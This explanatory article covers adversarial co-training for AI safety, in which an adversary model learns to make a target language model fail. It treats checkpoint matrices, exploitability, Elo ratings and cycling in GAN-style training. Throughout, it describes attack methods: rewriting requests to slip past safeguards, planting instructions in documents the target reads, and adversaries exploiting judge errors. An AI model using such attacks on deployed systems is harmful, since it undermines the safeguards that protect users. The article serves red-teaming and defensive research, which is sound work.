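# Will a co-trained adversary stay as strong as the model it is meant to test?

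## How can one tell whether an adversary is keeping up with its target?

Adversarial co-training tests and strengthens an AI model by training a second model, during the same run, to make it fail. The model under test is the target (papers on language models call it the defender), and the model that looks for its failures is the adversary (or attacker). The adversary gets a higher reward when the target fails, and the target gets a higher reward when it withstands the attack. Both keep learning, so each faces an opponent that changes during training.

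Co-training with an adversary predates its use on language models. In a generative adversarial network (GAN), a design from 2014, a generator makes samples such as pictures while a discriminator learns to tell them from real data. Programs for Go, chess and poker have trained by self-play, which *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes as an agent interacting with copies or past versions of itself.

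*Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) trains a single language model as both adversary and target. In each round, the adversary rewrites a plain request to get past the target's safeguards, the target answers the rewritten request, and a separate judge model labels the exchange. The adversary gains points if the target gives a harmful answer or refuses a harmless question, and the target loses the same number. Half of the starting requests are harmless, because otherwise the target could win by refusing everything. Reinforcement learning then updates both roles, making higher-scoring behaviour more likely.

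Developers train an adversary alongside its target because a fixed set of attacks becomes less useful as the target learns to resist it. The usual alternative is to collect attacks against a finished model, retrain the model to resist them and start again, so each side trains against an outdated version of the other. Liu and colleagues trained a target on a fixed set of attacks, and it soon resisted nearly all of them. But on a benchmark of disguised harmful requests, the version built on the open model Qwen2.5-14B still failed 51% of the time, compared with 27% for a version trained by self-play and 74% for the original model. In OpenAI's *GPT-Red*, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) replayed attacks that their adversary had found in training. The attacks worked much more often on earlier GPT-5 models than on later ones, in some cases nearly twice as often.

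Co-training helps only if the adversary keeps improving, because once it stops learning, the target faces a fixed set of attacks.

### Best response, equilibrium and exploitability

Game theory has exact terms for how good an adversary is and how good it could be. In an invented game, the adversary can use disguised requests, which are worded to look harmless, or planted instructions, which are hidden in a document that the target reads. The target can focus on guarding against one or the other. Each cell gives the chance that the attack succeeds.

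| | Target guards against disguise | Target guards against planting |
|---|---|---|
| **Adversary disguises** | 10% | 70% |
| **Adversary plants** | 50% | 10% |

A best response is the strategy that does best against one fixed opponent. Neither side has a fixed choice that is safe. For example, if the target always guards against disguise, the adversary's best response is to plant instructions, which works half the time. If the target guards against planted instructions instead, the best response is disguise, which works 70% of the time.

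The target is safer if it mixes its defenses. Suppose it guards against disguise 60% of the time and against planting the other 40%. Disguised requests then succeed at a rate of 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 70 = 34%, and planted instructions at 0.6 × 50 + 0.4 × 10 = 34%, so the adversary gains nothing by preferring either. If the adversary disguises requests 40% of the time and plants instructions 60%, the target cannot get the success rate below 34% with any mix of defenses. This pair of strategies is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither side gains by changing its strategy alone, and 34% is the value of the game.

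Exploitability is the amount by which a best-responding opponent can beat that value against a fixed player. The target that always guards against disguise concedes 50%, so its exploitability is 16 percentage points. One that splits its guard evenly concedes 40% to disguised requests, for an exploitability of 6 points. In symbols, if *v*\* is the adversary's payoff at equilibrium and *v*(best response, target) its payoff from the best attack on this target, then

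exploitability of the target = *v*(best response, target) − *v*\*.

The definition works for either side, and some papers average it over both. Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020) note in *Approximate Exploitability* that the two equilibrium values then cancel in a zero-sum game, where one side's gain is exactly the other's loss. Computing the average therefore requires only the two best responses, not the value of the game, which is unknown for large games.

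Equilibrium is appealing for safety work because, as Liu and colleagues argue, a target at equilibrium answers every prompt safely, as measured by a judge's scores. The judge gives harmful answers negative scores and bare refusals zero. The target can always refuse, so at equilibrium it averages at least zero. If some prompt still drew a negative score, the adversary would gain by switching to that prompt, so the pair would not be at equilibrium. But the theorem doesn't show that training will reach equilibrium, and Liu and colleagues grant that exact equilibrium is hard to reach in practice. OpenAI's version departs from the pure game, with rewards that are usually asymmetric because the target must also finish its task.

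Training can miss the end point in several ways. The adversary may fall behind, improving more slowly than the target until its attacks are no longer much of a test. It may narrow, repeating a few kinds of attack and leaving the target's other weaknesses untested. The corresponding fault in GANs, where a generator produces only a few sorts of picture, is called mode collapse. Or the pair may cycle, as the two players in the table would if each kept switching to its best response, alternating between disguise and planting without either side getting better.

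### Why the training curve cannot settle it

The most readily available measure is the attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the adversary makes the target fail. Developers can plot it at every step of training, but it is limited because it compares each adversary only with the target at the same step.

If the adversary's success rate stays at 40% throughout training, both models could have improved enormously at the same pace, stopped learning in the first hour, or kept cycling through the same strategies. A falling rate is also ambiguous, because it could mean that the adversary has stalled or that it is improving more slowly than its target. The adversary may also come to rely on fewer kinds of attack without the rate changing, since a single trick that still works is enough to keep it up.

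An adversary's success rate against its current target is a poor measure of progress, because the target is changing too. Biologists recognised this problem before computer scientists did. Foxes that grow faster over the generations do not catch more rabbits if the rabbits have also grown faster. This is called the Red Queen effect, after the character in *Through the Looking-Glass* who has to run to stay where she is. In *Unpicking Tartan CIAO Plots*, a paper on programs that evolve against each other, Cartlidge and Bullock (2004) call plots of success against current opponents "effectively meaningless" as a sign of progress. In OpenAI's controlled experiments with self-play, the adversary's success rate dips and recovers repeatedly. Wallace and colleagues interpret the dips as healthy, with the target patching one strategy and the adversary finding another. They may well be right, but a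 pair that kept returning to old strategies could produce the same curve, so they also compared saved versions of the two models to check.

The success rate has a second weakness, which would matter even if neither opponent changed. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) observe in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that published rates mostly count goals reached, so the rate depends on how many tries each goal gets. An attack that works once in a hundred tries has a 98% chance (1 − 0.99³⁹²) of working at least once in 392 tries. The figure of 392 comes from a comparison by Huang and colleagues, in which one method had 392 sampled answers per request and its rival had one. The reported rates were 89% and 31%, but they are little help in judging which attack is better.

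Errors by the judge distort the rate further. If *a* is the true success rate, the measured rate will on average be

(share of real successes the judge catches) × *a* + (share of failures it wrongly counts) × (1 − *a*).

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example of two systems that each actually fail half the time, with a judge that is 80% accurate on both. The judge misses more failures than it wrongly reports for one system and does the reverse for the other, so the measured failure rates are 46% and 60%. In co-training, the judge's verdict is the adversary's reward, so training reinforces whatever the judge counts as a success, including its mistakes. A rise in the adversary's measured success rate may therefore be partly due to a rise in the judge's error rate.

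### Playing old versions against new ones

Because both models change during training, evaluators can save copies of each, called checkpoints, as training proceeds and then have every saved adversary attack every saved target. The results form a checkpoint matrix. The matrices below show attack success rates for two invented runs, each with three saved adversaries (A1 to A3) and three saved targets (T1 to T3).

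**An arms race**

| | T1 | T2 | T3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A1** | 40% | 20% | 5% |
| **A2** | 65% | 40% | 20% |
| **A3** | 85% | 65% | 40% |

**A cycle**

| | T1 | T2 | T3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A1** | 40% | 10% | 70% |
| **A2** | 70% | 40% | 10% |
| **A3** | 10% | 70% | 40% |

The diagonal from top left to bottom right shows the matches between an adversary and a target from the same point in training, which are the only matches a training curve records. All three values on the diagonal are 40 in both runs.

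Each row holds the adversary fixed, so it shows whether the target is improving. In the arms race, the first adversary's success rate falls from 40% to 20% to 5%, so each new target resists it better. The adversary's progress is visible down a column, where the target is fixed, and success against T1 rises from 40% to 65% to 85%. The diagonal is flat because both sides are improving at about the same pace.

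In the cycle, A1 succeeds 10% of the time against T2 but 70% of the time against T3, so the newest target has lost a defence that its predecessor had. The first column shows a similar loss in the adversary, since A2 beats T1 70% of the time and A3, one stage later, beats it only 10% of the time. A developer who saw only the 40% in the bottom right corner, which is the current adversary's success rate against T3, would not know that the saved copy of A1 breaks T3 nearly twice as often.

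The diagonal can show that an adversary is falling behind, but not whether it has stopped learning or is learning too slowly. Suppose the diagonal drops from 40% to 20% to 5%. If the adversary has stopped learning, all three rows will be 40, 20, 5, since A3 is no better than A1. If it is still learning but too slowly, the rows might be 40, 12, 1; 60, 20, 2; and 80, 35, 5. In the first case, the adversary's training needs repair, while in the second it may only need more time.

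This kind of comparison needs the same goals, the same number of tries and the same judge in every cell, for the reasons Chouldechova and colleagues give. It also needs enough attempts to separate real differences from chance. With a hundred independent attempts per cell, a measured success rate of 40% has a margin of error of roughly ten points either way, so a gap between 40% and 45% could easily be due to chance.

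The idea goes back to Dave Cliff and Geoffrey Miller's *Tracking the Red Queen* (1995), which grew out of experiments with simulated pursuers and evaders controlled by small neural networks that evolved against each other. At the end of a run, they tested the best individual of each generation against the best opponent from its own generation and every earlier one, then shaded the results on a grid. They expected steady progress to appear as a smooth gradation from dark to light, and cycling as diagonal bands. A full checkpoint matrix also includes matches against later opponents, such as those between old adversaries and new targets.

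Real grids were messier than the ideal ones. Cartlidge and Bullock collected 22 published examples and found smooth gradation in eight, no visible progress in four, and an irregular patchwork, which they call tartan, in the other ten. None had regular bands. Several researchers had taken tartan as evidence of cycling. Cartlidge and Bullock tested this reading by evolving two populations of twenty players at rock-paper-scissors, where they could know whether strategies were cycling. A simple encoding of the strategies gave regular cycles of about forty generations and clear bands. Irregular cycles gave tartan, but so did random drift, in which strategies change without the two sides responding to each other. Because the grid alone could not distinguish irregular cycles from drift, they advise looking at how the players behave, for instance by marking each generation in which one side mostly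 plays rock.

Another risk is that evenly spaced checkpoints can miss a cycle like theirs. Checkpoints saved exactly forty generations apart would have recorded the players at the same point in the cycle every time, so the matrix would have shown no change. Spacing checkpoints unevenly, or saving more of them, guards against this.

Olsson, Bhupatiraju and colleagues (2018) applied the method to GANs in *Skill Rating for Generative Models*. They saved twenty generators and twenty discriminators from one run on photographs of house numbers and recorded the results of every pairing in a matrix. Later generators fooled the discriminators more often, and the trend agreed with a standard measure of image quality. In a second experiment, they gave the GAN a toy task so easy that the generator mastered it by step 8,000. From then on the discriminators no longer gave useful judgments, even of samples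 from old and poor generators. The researchers fixed this by bringing in discriminators from another run, which had trained against several past generators at once and could still judge samples. The usefulness of a matrix therefore depends on the quality of the adversaries in it, and a target's wins against broken adversaries are not evidence that it is strong.

Olsson and colleagues also note that their matches score one sample at a time, so a generator that makes very few kinds of picture can still do well. Similarly, an adversary with one trick that works on every saved target gets high scores across its row. To detect this, one must separately count the kinds of attack it uses.

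### Why one rating per model is not enough

With fifty checkpoints on each side the matrix has 2,500 cells, and it is tempting to boil them down to one number per model. The best-known way of doing so is the Elo rating, which comes from chess. Each player has a number, and the gap between two players' numbers gives the predicted chance of a win:

chance that A beats B = 1 / (1 + 10^((rating of B − rating of A) / 400)).

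After each match, the winner takes some points from the loser, and takes more if the result was a surprise. The formula assumes that a single number can measure strength. If A usually beats B and B usually beats C, then A must be rated above C and should beat C even more often.

Elo ratings can mispredict results when strategies beat one another in a cycle. *Re-evaluating Evaluation* (Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues, 2018) illustrates this with rock-paper-scissors. The three strategies get equal ratings, so Elo predicts an even match between paper and rock, although paper always wins. The paper also considers three Go programs, Zen and two variants of DeepMind's AlphaGo, one relying on a network that evaluates positions (the value version) and the other on a network that proposes moves (the policy version).

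| Match | Actual win rate | Elo's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Value version against policy version | 70% | 41% |
| Policy version against Zen | 100% | 67% |
| Zen against value version | 60% | 42% |

Elo ratings predict the wrong favourite in two of the three matches. Balduzzi and colleagues explain that this happens because, when every player meets every other equally often, the final ratings depend only on each player's total score, and very different tables can share the same totals. In the invented cycle above, every row and column averages 40%, so all three adversaries would get one rating and all three targets another, about 70 points higher. The predicted success rate would be 40% in every cell, although the true rates range from 10% to 70%. In the arms race, by contrast, the row averages rise from 22% to 42% to 63%, and a rating would track the improvement well enough.

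Balduzzi and colleagues add that a player's rating rises when the pool includes many copies of an opponent it beats. In co-training, a developer who saved checkpoints mostly from a period when the adversary was weak would therefore inflate the rating of every target that can beat those checkpoints. Balduzzi and colleagues propose an extended rating, which gives each player extra numbers for the cyclic part of its results and correctly predicts the favourite in all three Go matches.

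The schedule of matches distorts ratings too. *Elo Ratings in the Presence of Intransitivity* (Hamilton, Kalenkova and Roughan, 2024) proves that when results depart from the pattern Elo assumes, the final ratings depend on who plays whom. For example, suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 70% of the time. If the schedule includes only A against B and B against C, Elo puts A 147 points above B and B 147 above C. It therefore predicts that A beats C about 84% of the time, when A actually does so 30% of the time. Leaving out a different pairing puts a different player on top. The paper also shows that for any fixed schedule linking all the players, exactly one set of ratings makes the expected changes zero, so the user gets no warning of the problem.

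In co-training, models naturally meet opponents mostly from their own stage, which is the worst schedule for telling whether the adversary is keeping up. To save computation, Olsson and colleagues left out matches between far-apart checkpoints of their GAN and found that a rating similar to Elo still tracked its progress. That worked because the GAN was improving. If the two far corners of the cycle table are removed (A1 against T3 and A3 against T1), the remaining results look like an arms race, with steeper gains than the real one. If only a few old-against-new matches can be run, they should be the ones in the corners.

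### Freezing the target and training a new adversary

Even a complete checkpoint matrix contains only opponents from the same run. A target may beat all of them and still lose to an attack that none of them tried. A stricter test is to freeze the target and train a new adversary solely to beat it.

Freezing the target simplifies the problem, because the adversary then faces an ordinary learning task with a fixed best response. Timbers and colleagues train a new adversary to look for that response, using reinforcement learning together with search, and call the amount it wins approximate exploitability. This figure is a lower bound, so if the new adversary breaks the target 60% of the time, the best possible adversary does so at least that often, and perhaps much more.

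How far below the truth such a bound lies is measurable in games where the exact answer is available. Timbers and colleagues tried several, with these results for adversaries built on neural networks:

| Game | Frozen player | Share of true exploitability found |
|---|---|---|
| Liar's Dice | moves at random | 94% |
| Liar's Dice | trained by a standard algorithm | 97% |
| Leduc poker (a very small poker game) | moves at random | 86% |
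| Leduc poker | trained by a standard algorithm | 93% |
| Two-player Texas hold'em | always folds | 100% |
| Two-player Texas hold'em | always calls | 69% |
| Two-player Texas hold'em | moves at random | 99% |

Most of these are close, but the 69% is concerning because a poker player who always calls is about as simple as an opponent can be. The search still missed nearly a third of the possible winnings against that player, while an older method with poker knowledge built in found 99%.

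The results in chess are more troubling. Timbers and colleagues trained their own version of AlphaZero, DeepMind's self-taught game program, and then trained new adversaries against successive checkpoints. The adversaries beat the agent saved after 50,000 training batches but failed against those saved at 100,000 or later. Winning strategies still existed, since stronger settings of the chess program Stockfish beat the finished agent. Timbers and colleagues think the new adversary never won a game to begin with, and so had nothing to learn from. In Go, however, the same procedure found a reliable way to win.

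A generally strong opponent cannot replace this kind of search. In Leduc poker, Timbers and colleagues also matched a player very close to equilibrium against the weak one trained by a standard algorithm. The near-equilibrium player won, but only by about 30% as much as a best response could have. Equilibrium play protects a player from losses but does not adapt to exploit the other side's mistakes. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, someone who picks at random only breaks even with an opponent who always plays rock. By the same logic, an adversary that co-training had brought all the way to equilibrium might be poor at finding flaws in some other target.

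The useful measure of whether a co-trained adversary is keeping up is the difference between its success rate and a new adversary's on the same frozen target. If the co-trained adversary succeeds 40% of the time and the new one reaches 75% with the same number of tries and the same judge, the co-trained one is at least 35 points short of the best response, whatever its training curve looked like. If the new one also reaches only 40%, the co-trained adversary may have kept up, or both may have missed the same weakness.

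Repeating the test on successive checkpoints tracks progress without relying on the adversaries from the original run. *Beyond Reasoning* (2025) does this for an agent that learned the bluffing game Liar's Poker by self-play, training new opponents against fixed checkpoints. The opponents' winnings drop to around 0.25 units a round against the more advanced checkpoints. This is encouraging, though the figure is again only a lower bound on what an opponent could win. The drop could come from a stronger agent or from a search that has more trouble getting started, as happened in chess.

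The standard way to tighten the bound is to search more than once. *Mean-Field Diffuser* (2026), which studies games with very many players, trains three best responses from different starting points and by different methods, gives each 50,000 practice runs, and keeps the strongest. It also checks that more training no longer helps any of them. This rules out having stopped too early, but all three searches could still be stuck in the same place, and the paper still calls its result a lower bound.

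The other limit is the amount of computation required. The searches in chess and Go used 68 of Google's specialised AI chips for a day. Timbers and colleagues suggest treating the amount of training a new adversary needs as a measure in its own right. By the strict definition, a strong chess program with one obscure losing line is as exploitable as a program that resigns on the first move, since a perfect opponent beats both every time. The amount of training needed would distinguish them, because only the first takes any effort to beat.

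## Why do two models trained against each other go round in circles?

A model trained on its own usually improves by changing its parameters in small steps that lower its error. If the steps are small enough, the error falls until no small change helps. When two models are trained against each other, every step by one changes which step is best for the other. The pair can keep moving indefinitely without either model improving, even in a game simple enough to work out by hand.

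### A game with two numbers

Suppose the target controls a number *x* and the adversary controls a number *y*. The adversary's payoff is f(*x*, *y*) = *xy*, so the target tries to lower the product while the adversary tries to raise it. The equilibrium is *x* = 0, *y* = 0, because neither side can change the product while the other's number is zero.

Each side learns by gradient steps. It works out how fast the product changes as its own number changes, then moves that number by *s* times the rate, where *s* is the step size. The rate is *y* for the target and *x* for the adversary, so if both move at once,

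new *x* = *x* − *sy*

new *y* = *y* + *sx*.

The squared distance from the equilibrium was *x*² + *y*². After the step it is

(*x* − *sy*)² + (*y* + *sx*)² = *x*² − 2*sxy* + *s*²*y*² + *y*² + 2*sxy* + *s*²*x*² = (1 + *s*²)(*x*² + *y*²).

The two terms in 2*sxy* cancel, so the squared distance is multiplied by 1 + *s*² at every step. With *s* = 0.1, it grows 1% a step. After 100 steps, the squared distance is 1.01¹⁰⁰ ≈ 2.70 times its starting value, and the distance is √2.70 ≈ 1.64 times its starting value. Daskalakis, Ilyas and colleagues (2017), in *Training GANs with Optimism*, prove the same result when each side controls a list of numbers.

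Starting from *x* = 1, *y* = 0, the adversary raises *y* because *x* is positive, and the target starts lowering *x* once *y* is above zero. By step 16 the target has brought *x* down to about zero, its equilibrium value. But *y* has climbed to 1.08, so the target keeps lowering *x* below zero, and the adversary then starts lowering *y*. A full lap takes about 63 steps, and each lap is about 37% wider than the last.

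Smaller steps only slow the spiral. With *s* = 0.05 and 200 steps, the distance grows 1.28-fold instead of 1.64-fold. With infinitely small steps, the pair would trace a perfect circle. *A Variational Inequality Perspective on Generative Adversarial Networks* (2018) shows that if the two models take turns, so that the adversary responds to the target's new number instead of its old one, the distance stays bounded but never shrinks to zero.

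### Skill and cycles

A cycle can also arise without gradients. Suppose Ann and Ben play rock-paper-scissors and take turns switching to the best response to the other's latest choice. Ann starts with rock. Ben answers with paper, Ann with scissors, Ben with rock, Ann with paper and Ben with scissors, which brings Ann back to rock, and the same six moves repeat. Each switch beats the other player's latest choice, but neither player becomes harder to beat, however many times the cycle repeats.

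*Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* (Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues, 2019) traces the problem to the assumption behind self-play that an agent which beats its predecessor also beats all the earlier ones. This is true in a transitive game, where the difference between two agents' ratings determines the result. In a purely cyclic game, every agent's wins and losses average out to zero. Balduzzi and colleagues prove that any symmetric zero-sum game is the sum of a transitive part, which one can think of as skill, and a cyclic part.

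*Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026), which applies this split to training language models on preferences, gives an explicit formula:

skill part of A against B = (A's average payoff) − (B's average payoff)

cyclic part = (actual payoff) − (skill part).

In an invented example with three agents, A beats B 80% of the time, B beats C 80% of the time, and A and C are evenly matched. If an agent's payoff is its win rate minus 50%, in percentage points, and playing itself counts as zero, A averages +10, B averages 0 and C averages −10.

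| Match | Payoff | Skill part | Cyclic part |
|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | +30 | +10 | +20 |
| B against C | +30 | +10 | +20 |
| C against A | 0 | −20 | +20 |

The cyclic part is pure rock-paper-scissors. It does not produce a cycle in training here because A's advantage in skill over C is just large enough to cancel it, so a learner that reached A could not do better by switching. If the skill gaps were half as large, C would beat A 60% of the time. The best response to A would then be C, the best response to C would be B, and the best response to B would be A again. A game with a cyclic part can therefore avoid cycles in training if differences in skill are large enough to cancel that part.

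Cycles can become more or less common as players improve. In *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*, Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020) propose that games such as Go and StarCraft II are shaped like a spinning top, where height is skill and width is the number of cycles among players of that skill. They found this shape in nine games. A spinning top is widest partway up, so if this is right, two models trained against each other are most likely to get stuck in cycles when both are competent but far from perfect.

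The theorem covers only symmetric games, where both sides choose from the same set of agents. This excludes GANs, as Balduzzi and colleagues note, and also an adversary facing a target. A similar subtraction still works on a checkpoint matrix. We predict each cell as its row average plus its column average minus the overall average, then subtract that prediction from the actual value. The leftovers are at most four points in the invented arms race between three saved adversaries and three saved targets, but reach thirty in the invented cycle. Large leftovers don't prove there is a cycle, since they could also come from adversaries that each specialise in a different weakness.

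### Why gradual learning does not settle either

Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2017) prove in *Cycles in adversarial regularized learning* that a large family of learning rules more cautious than jumping straight to the best response also fails to settle down. In this family, called "follow the regularized leader", each player keeps a running total of what every option would have earned so far and favours the options with the highest totals. A penalty term stops the player from putting all its probability on the current leader. The family includes versions of gradient descent and the standard model of natural selection between competing strategies.

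The theorem applies to two-player zero-sum games with an equilibrium in which both players use all their options. From almost every starting point, the players return arbitrarily close to it infinitely often. In the invented game of disguised requests and planted instructions, for example, the two sides' mixes would circle the equilibrium for ever.

In their proof, Mertikopoulos and colleagues consider a cloud of starting points, plotted by the differences between the running totals. Because an option's payoff depends on what the opponent is doing but not on the player's own mix, the cloud can change shape as the players learn but cannot change volume, so it can never shrink to a point. They then find a quantity that stays constant along every path, much as *x*² + *y*² does in the *xy* game with infinitely small steps, and use it to show that no path runs off to infinity. By a theorem that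 Henri Poincaré published in 1890, a flow that preserves volume and stays within bounds must keep returning to its starting point.

If some options are not part of any equilibrium, the players gradually abandon them and may cycle among the rest. They are sure to converge only when the game has a single equilibrium and each side plays just one option in it.

Cycling is easy to miss because these rules also guarantee that, over time, each player does about as well on average as if it had stuck to the best single option in hindsight. In two-player zero-sum games, the average of everything the players have done also approaches equilibrium. But a developer who stops training gets the latest pair of strategies, which could be anywhere on the loop. Daskalakis and colleagues point out that averaging the weights of all the saved networks doesn't solve this, because the guarantee for averages depends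 on a simple curvature that games between deep networks lack.

### The same loop in a GAN

GANs gave researchers a practical reason to study this problem, since their training often failed to settle. Mescheder, Geiger and Nowozin (2018), in *Which Training Methods for GANs do actually Converge?*, reduced the problem to a GAN with one parameter on each side. In their "Dirac-GAN", every piece of real data is the number 0, and the generator always produces the number θ. The discriminator scores a sample by multiplying it by ψ, so ψ is the slope of a straight line through zero. The generator lowers, and the discriminator raises,

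L(θ, ψ) = f(ψθ) + f(0), with f(*t*) = −log(1 + e^(−*t*)) in the original GAN.

Close to the equilibrium at θ = ψ = 0, this is the *xy* game with the payoff halved, plus a constant. If the generator's number is too high, the discriminator's slope steepens and pushes the number down. When the number reaches 0, the generator is perfect, but the slope is now at its steepest and pushes the number below 0. The discriminator then has to reverse its slope, and the process starts again. Mescheder and colleagues prove that simultaneous steps spiral outward at any learning rate. When they ran alternating steps, the pair went round in stable loops.

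They then checked which of the remedies in use at the time make the Dirac-GAN converge when the discriminator takes the usual fixed number of steps for each generator step.

| Method | What it changes | Does it settle? |
|---|---|---|
| Original GAN | Nothing | No |
| Wasserstein GAN (WGAN) | Uses a different loss and caps the discriminator's slope | No |
| WGAN-GP | Pulls the slope towards 1 | No |
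| Instance noise | Adds random noise to the samples | Yes, if it starts close enough |
| Zero-centred gradient penalty | Pulls the slope towards 0 | Yes, if it starts close enough |

A WGAN would settle if its discriminator were fully trained before each generator step, but developers rarely do this because it takes too much computation. Delgadino, Suassuna and Cabrera (2024), in *Generative Adversarial Networks*, found the same failure to settle in another small WGAN, where training ends up in a repeating loop from every starting point.

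The zero-centred penalty works because it removes the push at the moment when the generator is right. In the Dirac-GAN it charges the discriminator (γ/2)ψ², where γ sets the strength. Near the equilibrium the updates become

new θ = θ − *s*ψ/2

new ψ = ψ + *s*(θ/2 − γψ).

The extra term −γψ acts like friction on a pendulum, shrinking the slope at every step whatever the generator does. With a weak penalty, the pair spirals inward to the equilibrium. At γ = 1, it gets there without rotating. A stronger penalty also prevents rotation but slows the approach, and at γ = 2 the final stretch is nearly four times slower than at γ = 1. WGAN-GP does not settle at the equilibrium because its penalty is smallest at a slope of 1, so the discriminator keeps pushing a generator that is already perfect.

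Mescheder and colleagues extend the proof from one parameter to general GANs, but it holds only if the learning rate is small, training starts close to an equilibrium, the generator can match the data exactly, and the discriminator can detect any departure from the data. In their image experiments, GANs without a penalty quickly began producing only a few kinds of image, while those with a zero-centred penalty on real images trained stably.

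### Stepping towards where the opponent will be

A plain gradient step responds to the opponent's current parameters, but the opponent has changed by the time the step is complete. Optimistic and extragradient updates correct for this by changing the update rule without changing the models' objectives, whereas a gradient penalty changes the objectives.

In an extragradient update, each side takes a trial step, reads the slopes at the trial position, returns to where it was and takes the real step using those slopes. In the *xy* game this gives

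new *x* = *x* − *s*(*y* + *sx*)

new *y* = *y* + *s*(*x* − *sy*).

The squared distance now changes by the factor (1 − *s*²)² + *s*² = 1 − *s*² + *s*⁴, which is below 1 for any step size between 0 and 1.

An optimistic update avoids the trial step by forecasting the opponent's move from its previous one:

new *x* = *x* − *s*[*y* + (*y* − previous *y*)]

new *y* = *y* + *s*[*x* + (*x* − previous *x*)].

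Each bracket contains the opponent's next number if it moves as far as it did last time. The methods compare as follows with *s* = 0.1 and a starting distance of 1.

| Update | Distance after 100 steps |
|---|---|
| Plain, both sides at once | 1.64 |
| Plain, taking turns | Within about 5% of 1 |
| Extragradient | 0.61 |
| Optimistic | 0.61 |

Daskalakis and colleagues prove that in games of this product form, optimistic updates with a small step size bring the latest pair, not only the average, close to equilibrium. *Interaction Matters* (2018) strengthens this to exponentially fast convergence in a subset of those games. Daskalakis and colleagues also tried the existing remedies, including momentum, the WGAN-GP penalty and extra training for the discriminator, on a small GAN that had to learn the average of some data. Each made the loop smaller, and the extra training helped most, but none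 removed it.

Optimistic updates also improved real GANs, one generating short DNA sequences and another small photographs. They worked best when both networks took equal numbers of steps. This fits the theory, since a forecast based on the opponent's last step is less accurate if the opponent takes five steps at a time. Updating the adversary many times for each update of the target would weaken the method for the same reason.

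Noise is a more serious weakness. The calculations above use exact slopes, but in practice training estimates slopes from a small sample of data. Mishchenko, Kovalev and colleagues (2019), in *Revisiting Stochastic Extragradient*, point out that the existing version of extragradient for noisy slopes diverges on a simple product game when nothing bounds the players' numbers. They fix this by changing how the algorithm draws samples. In their GAN experiments, the new method needed fewer passes through the data, but each step took more computation, which offset part of the gain.

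### How stable GANs are now

Huang, Gokaslan and colleagues (2025) argue in *The GAN is dead; long live the GAN!* that GANs' long-standing reputation for instability is out of date. Their loss has the discriminator judge each generated image against a real one instead of alone. They prove that training with this loss can still fail to converge without a penalty, but that a zero-centred penalty on either the real or the generated images makes it converge near the equilibrium.

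In practice, penalising the discriminator's slope on real images alone was not enough. On a test with 1,000 kinds of image, training diverged early, even when the penalty's strength was varied a thousandfold. Penalising the slope on generated images as well made training stable. Huang and colleagues explain the discrepancy by the proof's assumption that training begins near the equilibrium, which is very unlikely in a real run. Away from the equilibrium, a powerful discriminator can have a gentle slope on real images and a very steep one on generated images. The method failed even though the proof supporting it was correct, which is a reason for caution when applying these theorems to larger models.

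The two penalties let Huang and colleagues drop the ad hoc tricks that earlier GANs relied on. Their model scored 2.75, compared with 3.78 for StyleGAN2, on a standard measure of the gap between generated and real faces (lower is better). They had not yet tested it on large images of varied subjects or on generating images from text.

Some of the instability has since returned as GANs have grown larger. In *Scalable GANs with Transformers*, Hyun, Lee and Heo (2025) found that simply enlarging a GAN built on transformers, the architecture behind most language models, made training increasingly unstable. They fixed this by adjusting the learning rate to the network's width and giving the generator feedback at intermediate stages. Their models then trained reliably at every size they tried, and the largest set a record for generating varied images in a single step. *Cross-scale Aligned Supervision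 for Training GANs* (2026) reports competitive results from a similar design, but notes that GANs have often scaled less well than rival methods.

### What may not carry over to language models

A language model trained against an adversary differs from the *xy* game in ways that could make cycling either more or less likely. The *xy* proof requires the two payoffs to be exact opposites, because otherwise the terms in 2*sxy* would not cancel. The rewards in language-model training need not be exact opposites. The proof also assumes that each side controls its own number. When one model plays both roles, as in the self-play of Liu and colleagues, a step that improves its attacks also changes its defences, so the two players are no longer separate. Language models also learn from rewards on sampled text, which makes their gradients noisy.

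The training method of Liu and colleagues also penalises the model for drifting from a fixed reference model, in proportion to how far its word probabilities have moved. The plain *xy* game has no such penalty, but adding a similar pull can stop the outward spiral. Suppose the pair starts at *x* = 1, *y* = 0, and each number is also pulled back towards its starting value with a strength of one tenth of its distance from that value. With a step size of *s* = 0.1, the pair then spirals inward and settles about 0.1 from the equilibrium. If the pull is weaker than about half the step size, the pair spirals outward again. The penalty probably has some of this damping effect in language models, while also shifting the resting point slightly away from the equilibrium.

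Whether a game has a cycle depends on its equilibrium. If the target can learn one policy that withstands every attack, it doesn't need to mix its defences, and the result of Mertikopoulos and colleagues doesn't imply that it will circle. If guarding against one kind of attack always weakens the guard against another, as in the invented game of disguise and planting, the theory predicts cycling. No theorem establishes which case describes a large language model.

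Experiments in other games suggest that the theory can overstate the problem. For a decade, researchers worried about cycling designed special algorithms for games with hidden information, such as poker. *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games* (Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues, 2025) compared several of these with ordinary policy-gradient methods, the family of reinforcement learning commonly used on language models. Across 7,000 training runs in five large games where exploitability could be computed exactly, the special algorithms did no better. The result is encouraging, but these games are much smaller than the space of possible conversations, so it does not rule out cycling in language models.

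Researchers who train language models against a learning discriminator take precautions against cycling. *Right in the Right Way* (2026) lists cycling and discriminators forgetting old samples as common failure modes of adversarial training. It therefore trains its discriminator on batches in which half the model-written answers are among the latest and half are picked at random from all those written so far. *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also reuses old samples, and gives the discriminator several training steps for each one the language model takes. Extra discriminator steps shrank the loop in the small GAN of Daskalakis and colleagues but did not remove it. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) comes closest to a guarantee. It proves that optimistic updates converge when combined with a penalty, but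 leaves stability in large-scale training for further study.

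## What happens when one side gets far ahead of the other?

Training can stall when one side wins so consistently that the other can no longer learn from the results. Researchers who study competitive evolution call this disengagement. An adversary whose attacks all fail gets the same score for each, so the scores don't show which attack came closest to working. A target that fails every time is also stuck, because none of its answers scores better than the rest. This differs from cycling, in which both models still learn from their matches but make no overall progress.

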